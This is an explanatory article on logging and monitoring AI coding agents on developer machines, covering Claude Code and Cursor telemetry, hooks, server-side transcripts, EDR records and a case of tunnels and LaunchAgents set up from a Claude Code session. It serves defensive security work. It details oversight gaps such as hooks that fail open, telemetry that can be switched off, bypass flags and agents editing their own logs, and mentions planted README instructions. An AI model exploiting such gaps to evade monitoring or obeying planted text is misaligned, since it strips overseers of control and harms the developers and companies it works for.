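# Monitoring AI coding agents on developer machines: logs, alerts and insecure design choices

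## What coding agents do on a developer's machine and where it is recorded

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools for reading files, editing code and running commands. A developer gives it a task in ordinary language, and it does the work on the developer's own laptop or workstation (in security jargon, the developer endpoint). The best-known products include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Companies whose developers use these products need to find out afterwards what an agent did and whether any of it was dangerous. They may also need to know why its code looks the way it does. Much of the public material on this comes from companies that sell the agents or software for monitoring them.

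The model only produces text. A program around it, the harness, supplies it with context, executes the actions it requests and asks the user for approval. Claude Code is a harness in this sense, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses the word for the layer that provides the tools and manages the model's context. A tool call is one request by the model to act, such as to read a file or run a shell command. A session is one continuous run of the agent, from the first prompt to the end of the work.

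### One task through the loop

Suppose a developer opens a terminal in a web application's folder and types "add password reset to this web app". Users who forget their password should receive an email with a link to choose a new password.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex handles a developer's request. The harness sends the request to the model provider, preceded by general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask for permission, any standing instructions from the user or the project, and the current folder. The reply contains either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call. For a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the conversation and queries the model again.

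For the password reset, the agent's first calls would probably list the folder and read the login code, the definition of the user table, and the settings file with the mail server's address and password. The model may then write a plan, and Codex has a dedicated tool for this. Next, the agent adds a page where users request a reset, a table for the reset tokens (the random strings that make each link unique), a function that composes the email, and a few tests. It runs shell commands to install a mail library, update the database and run the tests. If a test fails, the model receives the error text as the result of the call and uses it to make the next edit. At the end, the agent writes a short summary and, if the developer asked for it, makes a commit, which stores the change and a message in the code repository's history.

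The agent decides when its turn ends. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, such a loop stops when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. Passing tests are evidence that the task is complete, but in this example the agent wrote the tests.

Bolin explains that Codex resends the whole conversation with every request because it does not rely on the provider to store earlier requests. The text of each file the agent has read therefore leaves the machine, usually many times. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness replaces the conversation with a summary when it nears the limit. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost when this happens. An early instruction such as "links must expire after an hour" can thus be missing from the text the model receives but remain in the transcript,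 the stored text of the session. A transcript is therefore good evidence of what passed between the developer and the agent, but somewhat weaker evidence of what text the model received at a given step.

### The developer's account and the developer's approval

An agent on a developer's machine normally has no user account of its own. The harness and the commands it starts run under the developer's account. Anthropic says that Claude Code can run anything the developer could run from the command line. When the agent installs the mail library, an operating-system log that records the user behind each process shows the developer's account, just as it would if the developer had typed the command.

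Elastic's *13 million tool calls* goes further and calls the two indistinguishable to EDR. EDR (endpoint detection and response) is software that records the processes, files and connections on a machine and flags or blocks suspicious ones. Elastic sells EDR, and its post advertises an extra log that feeds its own products, so the company has a reason to present the gap as wide. An analyst can often trace a command back to the harness if the log also records each process's parent, but cannot do so from the user name. Even then, the analyst does not know whether the developer wanted the command or the agent picked up the instruction from something it read, such as a README file in which an attacker had planted it.

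Monitoring vendors are not alone in this concern. In a report from an international scientific meeting in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include traceable identity and auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. However, they too drew on input from the developers of the leading models.

A harness can also ask the developer for approval before an action. In Claude Code's Manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, it asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The developer in the example would have to answer before the agent installs the library and again before it changes the database. Manual mode used to be the norm, but recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the developer's place. Reads and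 most file edits inside the project folder skip the classifier, so it mainly checks shell commands and network operations. In the example, the agent would add nearly all the password reset code without review.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate controls in Codex. The sandbox limits what a command can technically reach, and the approval policy determines when Codex must ask before acting. In the usual setting for a project under version control, Codex may edit files and run commands in the project folder but has no network access, so it would ask for approval before downloading the mail library.

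A permission-bypass flag is a launch option that lets the agent act without these questions. With Claude Code's flag, `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, tool calls run immediately, except for anything a user or administrator has explicitly forbidden and a few other cases, such as a command that would delete the home directory. The Codex flag, `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox` (or `--yolo`), also disables the sandbox. Anthropic tells users to use its flag only in isolated environments such as containers and virtual machines, and OpenAI marks its flag as not recommended.

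Such a flag in a log means that the agent could run commands without anyone looking at them first. The remaining records are then more important, but the flag alone is poor evidence of wrongdoing, because a developer who runs the agent in a disposable container is using the flag as its makers intended.

### Four places that hold traces

After the session, traces of the password-reset task can remain in four places.

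- The harness can record the prompts, the model's messages, the tool calls with their results and the approvals, but it has no view of what a script does after the agent has started it, beyond the output that comes back.
- The operating system, usually with the help of an EDR product, can record processes, file changes and network connections for every program on the machine, but it has no record of the request that led to them.
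- The model provider, or a network gateway that the company places between its machines and the provider, receives the text of each request and reply, but events on the machine appear there only if a tool's output mentions them.
- The code repository keeps the committed code and the commit messages, but none of the file reads, the shell commands or the drafts that the agent threw away.

Settings largely determine whether these records exist and how much they contain. By default, Claude Code writes each message, tool call and result to a plain-text file in the developer's home directory. The file is convenient for an investigator, but it is stored on the machine being investigated, under the account that the agent uses. Anthropic's auto-mode classifier is set to block the agent's attempts to write to these files, but sessions with the bypass flag run without the classifier.

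Records of what an agent did are safer if a copy is kept off the developer's machine. Both Claude Code and Codex can export telemetry, the records a program or operating system emits about what it is doing. They use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for exporting such data. Larger companies usually send it to a SIEM (security information and event management) system, where the security team centrally stores and searches its logs. Both products leave this export off by default. Anthropic's *Observability with OpenTelemetry* says that, even when turned on, the export does not by default include the content that the agent reads and writes. OpenAI redacts the text of prompts unless an administrator decides otherwise. Both companies cite privacy, which is a real concern because prompts and files can contain source code, customer data and passwords. Elastic made a similar choice for its own staff.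 Its collector is a hook, an external program that the harness runs at fixed points in the loop, and it logs command lines and file paths but no file contents, prompts or model responses.

The provider has the text at least while the model processes it. Some customers have a contract for zero data retention, and Bolin notes that OpenAI does not keep their data, so these companies have to do their own recording, on the machine or at a gateway. In the repository, Claude Code can add a line to each commit that names Claude as co-author. A setting removes this line, so its absence does not show who wrote the code.

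The four records are most useful in combination. OpenAI (2026) describes how it runs Codex on its own staff's machines and observes that ordinary security logs mostly record what happened, such as a process starting, a file changing or a program attempting a connection. When its endpoint software raises an alert about Codex, an AI system for sorting alerts looks up the original request, the tool calls and the approval decisions in the Codex logs, and the security team reviews its analysis. OpenAI sells Codex and offers these logs as a feature of it, but using an agent's logs to interpret endpoint alerts makes sense whoever sells the agent. For example, a connection to an unknown mail server looks odd in the EDR record alone, but quite ordinary if the agent's logs show that the developer asked it to "add password reset".

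### What was done, what matters and what was decided

People examine an agent's session to answer three different questions, and a record that is enough to answer one may be of little use for another.

To establish what an agent did, an investigator reconstructs which files it read, which commands it ran, in what order, and what it changed. For a task as small as the password reset, the investigator can often do this almost completely with a full transcript and an operating-system log to check it against.

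The question of which actions matter is harder, because harmless and harmful sessions share most of their steps. The agent in the example read a settings file that contains the password of the mail server. A thief would read the same file. Claude Code's auto mode allows that read by default, since a great deal of legitimate work needs it. A detection rule that raises an alert at every such read would catch the thief and would also produce a stream of false positives, alerts set off by harmless activity. If the security team narrows the rule to get rid of them, it may lower the recall, which is the share of the real attacks that the rule finds. (The word applies in the same way to a code reviewer and the share of real flaws that the reviewer finds.)

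Finding out what the agent decided means examining the code and the reasons for it. The developer's brief request left almost everything about the security of the password-reset feature open. The *Forgot Password Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, lists some of what a safe version needs. The site should return the same message whether or not an account exists for the address, so that strangers cannot find out who is registered. The reset token must be random, long enough to resist guessing and stored securely, and it must expire and work only once. *Recovery and operations*, a guide for web developers, suggests a lifetime of 15 to 60 minutes. It also advises invalidating the token and replacing the password in a single database transaction, because otherwise two simultaneous submissions of the same link can both succeed.

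The address in the link is another of these choices, and it is easy to overlook. The email needs a complete web address, including the site's name. *How to implement Password reset feature in a web application?* describes a common shortcut, which is to take the name from the Host header, a field the browser fills in when it sends a request. On a badly configured server, an attacker can request a reset for someone else's account and put the name of their own site in that field. The application then sends the victim a genuine email with a link to the attacker's site. If the victim clicks the link, the attacker receives the token and can use it to set a new password.

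If the agent took that shortcut, the log of its actions would still be complete and accurate. It would show that the agent read the login code, edited five files, installed a library, ran the tests and committed the result. A test that requests a reset, follows the link and sets a new password passes in both the safe and unsafe versions, because the Host header holds the right name during the test. In a log like Elastic's, which records file paths but not contents, the two versions can look the same. A full transcript contains the line that builds the link, but it is one edit among many, nothing marks it as a choice between alternatives, and a reader has to know the attack to notice it.

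Security specialists would call this a design flaw, a vulnerability in what the system trusts or requires, even if every line of code does what its author intended. OWASP's *Insecure Design* (2021) separates design flaws from implementation defects because they have different root causes and remedies. An expiry check with a reversed comparison, for example, would be an implementation defect. Insecure design is still a category in the 2025 edition of OWASP's list of major web application risks (MITRE, *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A06:2025*). The flaw in the Host header example is at a trust boundary, the point where a system accepts data or a request from a source it does not control. The header comes from outside, but the program accepts it as correct information about itself.

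Static analysis, the automatic inspection of source code without running it, mostly checks for known insecure patterns. Someone could write a rule for this shortcut, but a token that never expires is harder to catch that way because the fault is a missing line of code.

The agent's reasons are even harder to recover. The model may have produced reasoning before the edit, but Codex receives the full reasoning only in encrypted form, along with a readable summary, and Anthropic removes the model's extended thinking even from its most detailed export. OpenAI advises developers to document decisions in commit messages so that others can audit them later. That would help here only if the developer or the agent had recognised that choosing the source of the link's address was a decision.

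## The agent's own logs in Claude Code and Cursor

The harness is the natural place to start an investigation because the developer's request and every tool call pass through it. A company can log this activity by switching on the harness's built-in export, or by having the harness run the company's own program at each step to write the log. Elastic's security team used the built-in export for Claude Code and its own program for Cursor. Elastic sells the database that stores both logs, so its accounts of the two projects are partly advertising, but they include the working configuration, which readers can check against Anthropic's and Cursor's documentation.

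### Metrics, events and traces

Claude Code can export OpenTelemetry metrics, events and traces. Metrics are running totals, and Anthropic lists counters for sessions, lines of code, commits, pull requests, tokens, estimated cost, active time and accepted or rejected edits. Events are individual timestamped records, such as one for each prompt and one for each finished command. Traces, which are still in beta, show the steps that follow a prompt as a tree, with the duration of each step.

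After the password-reset task, the metrics might show that a developer's session added 240 lines, produced one commit and cost 90 cents. An investigator cannot tell from these totals whether the agent read the file with the mail server's password, because they don't include file names, commands or the order of actions. Adding such details to the metrics would work poorly, because a metrics database keeps a separate series for every combination of label values, and a label with a new value for each prompt would make it grow without end. Anthropic therefore attaches the prompt's identifier only to events. Metrics can still help flag an odd session, for instance through an alert on a cost spike, but someone then has to read the events to find out what happened.

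Traces record separately how long each tool call waited for permission and how long it took to run. A reader can see, for example, that a developer approved a long shell command after half a second, which is hardly enough time to read it. When tracing is on, Claude Code also passes the trace's identifier to the shell commands it starts. The harness cannot record what happens inside a script, but a script that uses this identifier can report its own steps into the same trace. This only partly fills the gap, because an attacker's script will not report what it does.

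### Five events and some others

Niemi, in *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic*, describes the pipeline that Elastic's security team built for Claude Code and for Cowork, an agent in Anthropic's desktop app. Each machine sends its events to a gateway, which checks an access token, sorts the records by product and passes them to Elasticsearch, Elastic's database. The team had to make two adjustments there. The database by default treats the incoming values as text, so it could not add up costs or durations until the team declared those fields to be numbers. The details of a tool call also arrive as one long string, and a processing step takes it apart so that analysts can search for a particular command or MCP server. (An MCP server is a service that offers an agent extra tools or data through the Model Context Protocol, such as access to a company's Slack or GitHub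 account.)

The pipeline uses five types of event.

| Event | When Claude Code logs it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| `user_prompt` | Someone submits a prompt | Length of the prompt; its text only if switched on |
| `api_request` | The harness sends a request to the model | Model, tokens, estimated cost, duration |
| `tool_decision` | The harness or the user allows or refuses a tool call | Tool, accept or reject, source of the decision |
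| `tool_result` | A tool has finished running | Success or failure, duration, size of the result; the command or other arguments only if switched on |
| `api_error` | A request to the model fails | Error message, status code, number of attempts |

A refused tool call has a `tool_decision` event but no `tool_result` event, since the tool never ran. If the company has switched on tool details, the decision event includes the refused shell command. Both events for an accepted call have the same `tool_use_id`, so an analyst can match them even when several tools run at once.

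The `session.id` field identifies each event's session, `prompt.id` links the event to the prompt that led to it, and `event.sequence` is a counter for ordering events. For developers who sign in with a Claude account, `user.email` and `organization.id` identify the person and the company. Anthropic warns that these account fields are missing when Claude Code runs with a plain API key or through a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock. The events then identify only the installation and the session, so the company has to add the developer's name itself through a configuration variable.

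Anthropic's current documentation describes more than two dozen events, and the ready-made integration described in Elastic's *Claude Code* now processes thirteen of them. Several are useful in an investigation. `permission_mode_changed` records a switch between permission modes, such as from Manual mode to one without permission prompts. `mcp_server_connection` records each attempt to connect to an MCP server. `plugin_loaded` and `hook_registered` list the extensions that were active when the session began, any of which could have influenced the agent. `subagent_completed` marks the end of work that the agent delegated to a second agent, and `api_refusal` marks a request that the model declined. `compaction` records when the harness summarises the conversation. If code written after that event ignores an instruction given before it, a plausible explanation is that the summary omitted the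 instruction.

Claude Code only emits this stream. Anthropic leaves it to the customer's SIEM to compare sessions, establish what is normal and raise alerts. Small mismatches between Claude Code's output and the customer's configuration can also lose data. Niemi's gateway recognises Claude Code by the service name `claude-code`, but sessions from the Code tab of the desktop app use `claude-code-desktop`, which Anthropic advises customers to add to their filters.

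### Rebuilding a session

The following log is invented, but its field names come from the current documentation. It covers two developers, one of whom has asked for the password reset. It omits the `api_request` events to keep it short, which causes some of the gaps in the numbering.

| Time | `session.id` | `event.sequence` | Event | Details | Decision source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:14:02 | s-41 | 6 | `user_prompt` | add password reset to this web app | |
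| 10:14:05 | s-77 | 31 | `tool_result` | Edit, succeeded | `config` |
| 10:14:06 | s-41 | 9 | `tool_result` | Read `config/mail.env`, succeeded | `config` |
| 10:14:06 | s-41 | 8 | `tool_decision` | Read, accept | `config` |
| 10:14:19 | s-41 | 11 | `tool_decision` | Bash `npm install nodemailer`, accept | `user_temporary` |
| 10:14:27 | s-41 | 12 | `tool_result` | Bash `npm install nodemailer`, succeeded | `user_temporary` |
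| 10:14:41 | s-41 | 14 | `tool_decision` | Bash `npm test`, accept | `user_permanent` |
| 10:14:52 | s-41 | 15 | `tool_result` | Bash `npm test`, failed | `user_permanent` |
| 11:30:10 | s-41 | 3 | `user_prompt` | I fixed the test, run it again | |
| 11:30:15 | s-41 | 5 | `tool_decision` | Bash `npm test`, accept | `config` |
| 11:30:26 | s-41 | 6 | `tool_result` | Bash `npm test`, succeeded | `config` |

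Filtering on session s-41 removes the other developer's edit. Sorting the rest by time, and by `event.sequence` where two times are equal, puts the permission to read the mail settings before the read itself. The sorted events show that the agent read the settings file, installed a mail library and ran the tests, which failed. More than an hour later the developer resumed the session, and the tests passed.

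Sorting by `event.sequence` alone would put the session's events out of order. According to Anthropic, whose program writes the field, the count starts at zero each time a Claude Code process starts. A resumed session keeps its `session.id` but its numbering restarts, so the number 6 occurs twice in the example, once for the original prompt and once for the last test run. If a developer clears the conversation, Claude Code assigns a new `session.id` but continues to count, so one afternoon's work appears as two sessions in the log. Niemi describes the field differently, as a counter that rises steadily within each session, and the field list in Elastic's integration describes it as a number within a prompt turn.

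The last column shows the source of each permission. The developer answered "Yes" when asked about the installation, and Claude Code logged that answer as `user_temporary`. For the first `npm test`, the developer chose not to be asked again, so Claude Code logged `user_permanent` and saved a rule in the developer's personal settings. The test run after the break matched that rule, so its source is `config`.

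An analyst who searches only for `user_permanent` will therefore find when a developer gave a standing permission, but none of the commands that later ran under it. Those commands are logged as `config`, as are calls allowed by company policy, a launch option or the current permission mode, and calls to tools that Claude Code treats as harmless. The event does not indicate which of these applied. To find out whether a person ever approved `npm test`, the analyst has to search backwards for the original choice, possibly through weeks of other sessions. `config` is presumably also the usual value in auto mode and in sessions with the permission-bypass flag, because the permission mode determines whether a call is allowed. `permission_mode_changed` helps if the mode changed during the session, but there is no change to record if the session began in bypass mode.

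Anthropic uses `user_temporary` both when a developer accepts a single shell command and when a developer allows file reads or edits for the rest of the session. Niemi's table gives only the single-call meaning. The other two sources are `user_reject`, when the developer says no, and `user_abort`, when the developer dismisses the question without answering. A sixth value, `hook`, means that a hook made the decision.

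### Defaults and central settings

The export is off by default. Once a company turns it on, the events contain metadata such as prompt lengths, tool names, sizes and durations. Separate switches add the text of prompts, the details of tool calls (commands, file paths and MCP server names), file contents and command output in traces, and the complete requests and responses between the harness and the model. Without the tool-details switch, the log in the example would show three shell commands and one file read in session s-41, but not which commands or which file. Niemi's published configuration turns on tool details and prompts.

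With tool details on, Claude Code exports shell commands in full but cuts any other argument at 512 characters, so the log will not contain all of a long file that the agent writes.

A developer can turn the export on in a personal settings file, but a company that depends on the log will want to control the setting itself. It can do this through Claude Code's managed settings, which the IT department installs with its device-management software or distributes from Anthropic's admin console. These take precedence over the developer's own settings. Niemi writes that users cannot override them, and Elastic's integration page says that they prevent anyone from silently redirecting or disabling the telemetry.

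The documentation supports this only with conditions. Before version 2.1.217, even if a company set the destination for all telemetry, a developer could send one kind of data elsewhere with a more specific setting. Claude Code now removes such settings at startup. But different rules apply to the variables that decide whether metrics and logs leave the machine at all. If the managed settings fix the destination but leave out these variables, a developer can still turn the logs off, and so can a settings file in a repository the developer has merely downloaded. Such a file cannot turn telemetry on or choose where it goes. Niemi's configuration includes the variables for both metrics and logs, so it avoids this problem.

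Logs can fail to arrive even when the export is configured correctly. Cowork runs in a sandbox, and Niemi warns that its export fails silently unless an administrator allows the sandbox to reach the gateway. For Claude Code, Anthropic recommends submitting a prompt after setup and checking whether the event arrives. Since version 2.1.274, each Claude Code session also sends a `managed_settings_resolved` event that lists the sources of central settings the session found. A company can use this event to look for machines that never received the policy.

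### Hooks in Cursor

For Cursor, Elastic used hooks instead. According to Cursor's *Hooks*, a hook can run at the start of a session, before a shell command or file read, or after an edit, among other points. Cursor sends the hook program a description of the event through standard input, in JSON, a text format for structured data. Every hook in an agent session receives the conversation's ID, the model's name, the Cursor version, the open project folders, the transcript's path and the user's email address, if there is one. A hook that runs before a tool call also receives the tool's name and input, such as the command `npm install` and the folder to run it in.

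For some events, Cursor waits for the program's response, which can allow the action, deny it or, at some points, change it. In Cursor's example, the program replaces `npm install` with `npm ci`, which installs the exact versions the project has locked. A log entry written before the action may therefore show a command that never ran in that form, so it helps to record what happened afterwards too.

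Even a hook that only records events therefore has to answer. Elastic's collector, a shell script of about 280 lines, reads the event, immediately answers "allow" if Cursor is waiting, and only then writes a line to a log file. Software already on the machine forwards that line to Elasticsearch. Because the answer goes out first, a full disk or a bug in the logging code cannot hold up the agent. Elastic considered blocking dangerous commands but decided against it for the first version because it expected developers to uninstall anything that slowed them down.

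If a hook crashes or times out, Cursor lets the action proceed. This default, called failing open, is fine for a hook that only records actions, because the worst outcome is a missing log line. It is much less suitable for a security control, because an attacker who can crash the hook can disable the control. The `failClosed` option blocks the action when a hook fails, but an administrator has to set it for each hook. A hook can also return "ask", which should make the developer confirm the action, but Cursor accepts this answer without enforcing it for the general hook that runs before every tool call.

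A missing hook causes no error. The agent works as usual and the log has no entry, just as if the developer had not used the agent that day. During Elastic's own rollout, its deployment tools reported success on every machine, but no events arrived because Cursor had read the hook configuration only at startup, and the team had to prompt developers to restart it. (Cursor now says it reloads the file automatically.) Elastic also found that a script with a space in its path never ran and produced no warning.

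In the first two months after the rollout in May, the collector recorded over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines and nearly 900 users. File reads outnumbered shell commands by about four to one. From the log, Elastic also got its first reliable list of the MCP servers in use. There were more than 300, and 86% had only one or two users. These are Elastic's own counts of its own staff, and other companies' may differ. Still, they make it plausible that a security team relying on what developers remember to mention will miss most of the outside services the developers' agents can reach.

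### Built-in export and hooks compared

Claude Code's export includes the source of each permission, the cost of each request and failures of the connection to the model. Elastic's sample record for Cursor has no field for who approved a command, but a hook can receive more of the content. Elastic says that its Cursor log leaves out prompts and the model's reasoning, and attributes this to the events that Cursor exposes. That is now only part of the explanation, because Cursor offers hooks for submitted prompts, the agent's responses and its "thoughts", but Elastic's collector does not register them.

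Coverage also depends on where the agent runs and which account the developer uses. Elastic's hooks work in both the Cursor editor and its command-line version, and the command-line version produced nearly a fifth of the events. Cursor's cloud agents work on remote machines and run only some of the hooks. They skip hooks for MCP calls, ignore any set up in a developer's home directory, and may spend their first turns in a read-only environment where no hooks run. Elastic distributes some of its hooks through its company Cursor account, so those hooks do not reach developers logged in with a personal account.

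Cursor's hooks take more work to set up than Claude Code's logging, which only needs an administrator to write one settings file and point it at a collector. For Cursor, Elastic had to write and maintain a script and produce a version for Windows. To reach Linux workstations that it does not manage centrally, it used a hook command that contains a compressed copy of the script and installs it on first use. In both projects, the team also had to turn nested data into fields that analysts can search, which Elastic says took much longer than connecting the log to the database.

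Both methods depend on the harness maker, which can change the data between versions. Anthropic's documentation has dozens of notes that a field was added in a certain version or used to mean something else. Elastic reports that the data Cursor passes to hooks also changes, so Elastic keeps a copy of the original input in each record to avoid losing new fields. Claude Code has hooks too, which can be commands, web addresses or prompts to a model, according to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*. These hooks receive the same `tool_use_id` that appears in the exported events. A company can therefore run both methods and match their records, but it then has to maintain both.

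Neither method can record what a script does after the agent has started it. To see that, an analyst has to join the events with the operating system's process records. The two methods also don't cover agents that the security team doesn't know about. *Securing Claude Code* (The Hacker News, 2026) cites a survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. In it, 68% rated their visibility into AI agents as high, yet 82% had discovered in the past year an agent that security, IT or governance staff did not know about. The survey's sponsor, Token Security, sells products for finding and governing such agents, but the discrepancy is still hard to dismiss because the same respondents gave both answers.

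### One format for several agents

A company whose developers use Claude Code, Codex and Cursor has three sets of records in three formats. Searching for every agent that ran a particular command last week takes three queries, and someone has to update a query whenever its vendor changes a field.

Agent Beacon, an open-source program from Asymptote Labs, is meant to solve this on the machine itself. According to Help Net Security's *Agent Beacon*, the program finds the agents on a computer and configures each by whatever method that agent supports. It sets up Claude Code and Codex to send their OpenTelemetry data to a local collector, and it uses hooks for Cursor. The collector converts the data from both methods into one log of JSON events, which a company can inspect in a local dashboard or forward to its SIEM. D'Souza, the chief executive of Asymptote Labs, writes in *Agent Visibility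 Beyond the Endpoint* that Beacon now supports more than twelve agents and more than eight SIEM products. The company intends to build policy controls on top of Beacon.

D'Souza told Help Net Security that the industry has no standard way to write detection rules for agents because it has no common schema, or agreed set of fields. That seems right, since a rule for "the agent ran a command that nobody approved" cannot work across products that define approval differently. He also believes Beacon is the first comprehensive attempt at a common schema, which is harder to assess. *Trove*, another open-source project, advertises the same kind of conversion for 17 coding agents. Having two competing common formats is better than having a dozen proprietary ones, but neither is a standard yet.

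Conversion also cannot add data that a harness never exposed. Beacon records Cursor's approval decisions only where Cursor passes them to hooks. Beacon's current build has no kernel or process monitoring, so it depends largely on the harness's reports for what an agent did locally. This limits D'Souza's claim in *Introducing Beacon* that security teams can follow the chain from an agent's request to the local action.

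### Transcripts from Anthropic's servers

Since August 2026, some of Anthropic's customers can get records of Claude Code sessions through the Compliance API, without collecting anything themselves. Companies with an Enterprise contract use this API to retrieve data about their employees' use of Claude. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced a beta that adds sessions from both products, each as a single transcript with prompts, responses and tool activity. Only the primary owner of the customer's account can turn the API on, according to Anthropic, and it has no record of sessions that ended before it was turned on.

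Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* explains that Anthropic records each conversation on its own servers as the requests arrive. The recording doesn't run on the developer's machine, so a failed hook or a repository setting can't stop it. The transcript includes text that the default OpenTelemetry events leave out, such as the contents of files the agent read and the output of its commands. Anthropic cuts off long passages at 10,000 bytes unless the customer requests a higher limit, up to about a megabyte. When the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, the transcript marks that point and continues with the new text, which makes it better evidence of what the model received than the transcript on the developer's machine.

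The omissions matter to an investigator:

- It covers only sessions in which the developer signed in with the company's Enterprise account. Sessions with an API key from Anthropic's developer console, sessions through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, and Claude Code's cloud sessions are missing, as are sessions with zero data retention.
- It leaves out the model's thinking, the system prompt, the definitions of the tools and the configuration of MCP servers. Images and PDFs appear only as placeholders.
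- It has no field for how a tool call got its permission, and no information about the machine, such as the folder in which the agent was working. The OpenTelemetry export has both.
- It contains only what reached Anthropic. In the company's words, the transcripts do not show "what occurred on the device".

The last point applies to every harness log to some degree, but more so here. If the agent starts a script that uploads a folder and prints "done", Anthropic receives only the command and the word "done". The Hacker News adds that the interface doesn't cover hooks and configuration on the machine or any use of other companies' models. A company that uses both Claude Code and Cursor would therefore have Anthropic's transcripts for Claude Code but still need hooks for Cursor.

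The interface is also slower than the export. The export sends OpenTelemetry events as the session runs, whereas the customer has to fetch transcripts, and Anthropic says new messages typically become available within minutes. That delay is fine for a legal request or a later investigation, but less so for stopping an attack in progress.

### Prompts, source code and passwords in the logs

More detailed logs help an investigator but can also do more damage if they leak. The agent in the example read a settings file containing the mail server's password. The default events include neither the file's path nor its content. Turning on tool details adds the path to the events, and turning on tool content adds the file's text, including the password, to the trace. If the company exports complete requests and responses, the password appears in the export many times, because each request includes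 the conversation so far. Anthropic's server-side transcripts have the same problem, and Anthropic says it doesn't mask credentials or personal data in them. An attacker who gets into the log store may find more working passwords there than on any single developer's machine.

Leaving out file contents reduces the risk but does not remove it. A developer may paste a password into a prompt, and a shell command may contain an access token, since Claude Code exports the full command. Elastic's Cursor log may have the same problem. Elastic won over its engineers by assuring them that the log leaves such content out. But each record keeps a copy of the original hook input, and Cursor's input after a successful tool call includes the tool's output. Unless the script strips that field, the log would contain the output of commands and file reads. A company that copies the design should check a few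 complete records before it promises its staff the same.

Redaction is easy to get wrong for similar reasons. A collector can delete the text of prompts before it stores the events, but since version 2.1.287 Claude Code sends this text in two fields, `prompt` and `prompt_text`, and a rule that deletes only `prompt` leaves a full copy in `prompt_text`. The switch that turns on the text of prompts also turns on the text of the model's responses unless an administrator sets another variable. With a current version of Claude Code, a company that adopted Niemi's configuration to see what developers ask would therefore also store the responses, which may quote source code. Elastic notes that versions before 2.1.101 could put prompts and tool content into traces even with all the switches off.

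Beacon has the opposite default and records everything unless the company chooses a mode that leaves out prompts, command output or code changes. This suits a security team that does not yet know what data it will need, but it is a poor choice for a company that has not decided who may read the records. D'Souza plans to add controls over which groups can see the data.

Elastic limited access to its hook log from the start. It compares the log to a record of the internet addresses each employee has looked up, which is useful in total but sensitive for any one person. Its database hides the log's fields from general security staff, so only the small team that runs the pipeline can see them. Before the rollout, Elastic also published an internal page on what it collects, who can search it and why, and it reports that nobody objected to the idea. The hook log omits prompts by design, but the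 configuration that Niemi published for Claude Code includes them, so developers at the same company may be monitored to rather different degrees depending on which agent they use.

Retention periods differ even more. Elastic's script deletes its local log files after 30 days, and Claude Code by default deletes the transcripts on the developer's machine after the same period. Anthropic keeps the transcripts for the Compliance API for six years unless the customer has set another period. A short period limits what a thief can take, but design flaws are often found late. If a tester discovers four months after the commit that the password-reset link takes its address from the Host header, the local transcript of the session that wrote it will normally be gone. Whether anyone can still read what the developer asked for then depends on a retention setting chosen before the flaw was found.

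## Operating-system logs of a tunnel opened on a Mac

An investigator needs the operating system's records to follow a program after the agent has started it. Elastic describes a July 2026 case that its researchers pieced together from such records, collected by its own EDR product, Elastic Defend. On a developer's Mac, shells started by Claude Code logged in to a web application at a public tunnel address, opened a tunnel to the internet and installed background programs to keep it open.

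A laptop usually sits behind a firewall that blocks connections from outside. A tunnel gets around the firewall by having a program on the laptop open an outgoing connection to a tunnel service, which provides a public web address and passes visitors back through that connection. Developers use tunnels to show a client an unfinished website, and attackers use them to keep access to a machine. A LaunchAgent is a settings file that makes macOS start a program when the user logs in and, if so configured, restart it whenever it stops. The macOS process `launchd` reads these files and starts the programs.

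### Four days in July

Two searches led the researchers to this machine on 23 July. One began with a domain that a process under Claude Code had contacted. The domain had a bad reputation on VirusTotal, a site that collects the verdicts of many antivirus products. The other search began with a group of related alerts, including one named "Persistence via GenAI Tool". The machine had been producing alerts since 20 July.

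On that day, Elastic Defend flagged VPN software as malicious, which Elastic concedes may be noise. On 21 July, a shell ran a Python script from a temporary folder, and the script connected to an analytics service, apparently to fetch data rather than send it out. The same day, `cat`, a text utility, accessed the file where Claude Code keeps its notes on a project between sessions. The agent may simply have updated its own notes through the shell. On 22 July, alerts about AI tools starting other programs jumped, though many of these alerts were probably routine. The main events followed on 23 July.

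| Step | Records | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code runs with fewer approval questions | Process: a permission-bypass flag in the launch command | None named |
| Login to a web application at a tunnel address, then a request for its spending figures | Process: a shell under Claude Code starts `curl`, with the user name and password in the command line. File: session files in a temporary folder. Network: connections to addresses of two free tunnel services, localhost.run and Cloudflare | Unusual Network Connection to Suspicious Top Level Domain |
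| Tunnel to the laptop | Process: `cloudflared`, Cloudflare's tunnel program, starts. Network: it contacts the Cloudflare server that sets up free tunnels | Unusual Network Connection to Suspicious Web Service |
| Another tunnel program | File: a copy of `ngrok` in the project folder. Process: its parent is a shell at first, later `launchd` | Malicious file |
| Automatic restart | File: LaunchAgents for the tunnel and for a watchdog. Process: macOS's own tools edit and load them. Network: a check that the public login page responds | Persistence via GenAI Tool |
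| Check on related programs | Process: a search for running programs by name | Process Discovery via Built-In Applications |

The table follows Elastic's order, which is probably not strictly chronological. Elastic's account gives no times of day, and it lists the login before the start of `cloudflared`. Some logins, however, went to a Cloudflare tunnel address, which works only while a tunnel is running. The log doesn't include the arguments of the `cloudflared` command, so the researchers reconstructed the command from how people normally start the program.

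### Two readings of the same records

Elastic did not decide whether this was an attack. Several details look like an attack. The session sent a password to an address on an anonymous free service, repeated a request until the server answered, much as malware checks in with its controller, and printed status messages in Russian. But the same records also fit a developer who had the agent set up remote access to a private dashboard. The LaunchAgents for the server, the tunnels and the watchdog have related names, and the requested figures were about spending and advertisements.

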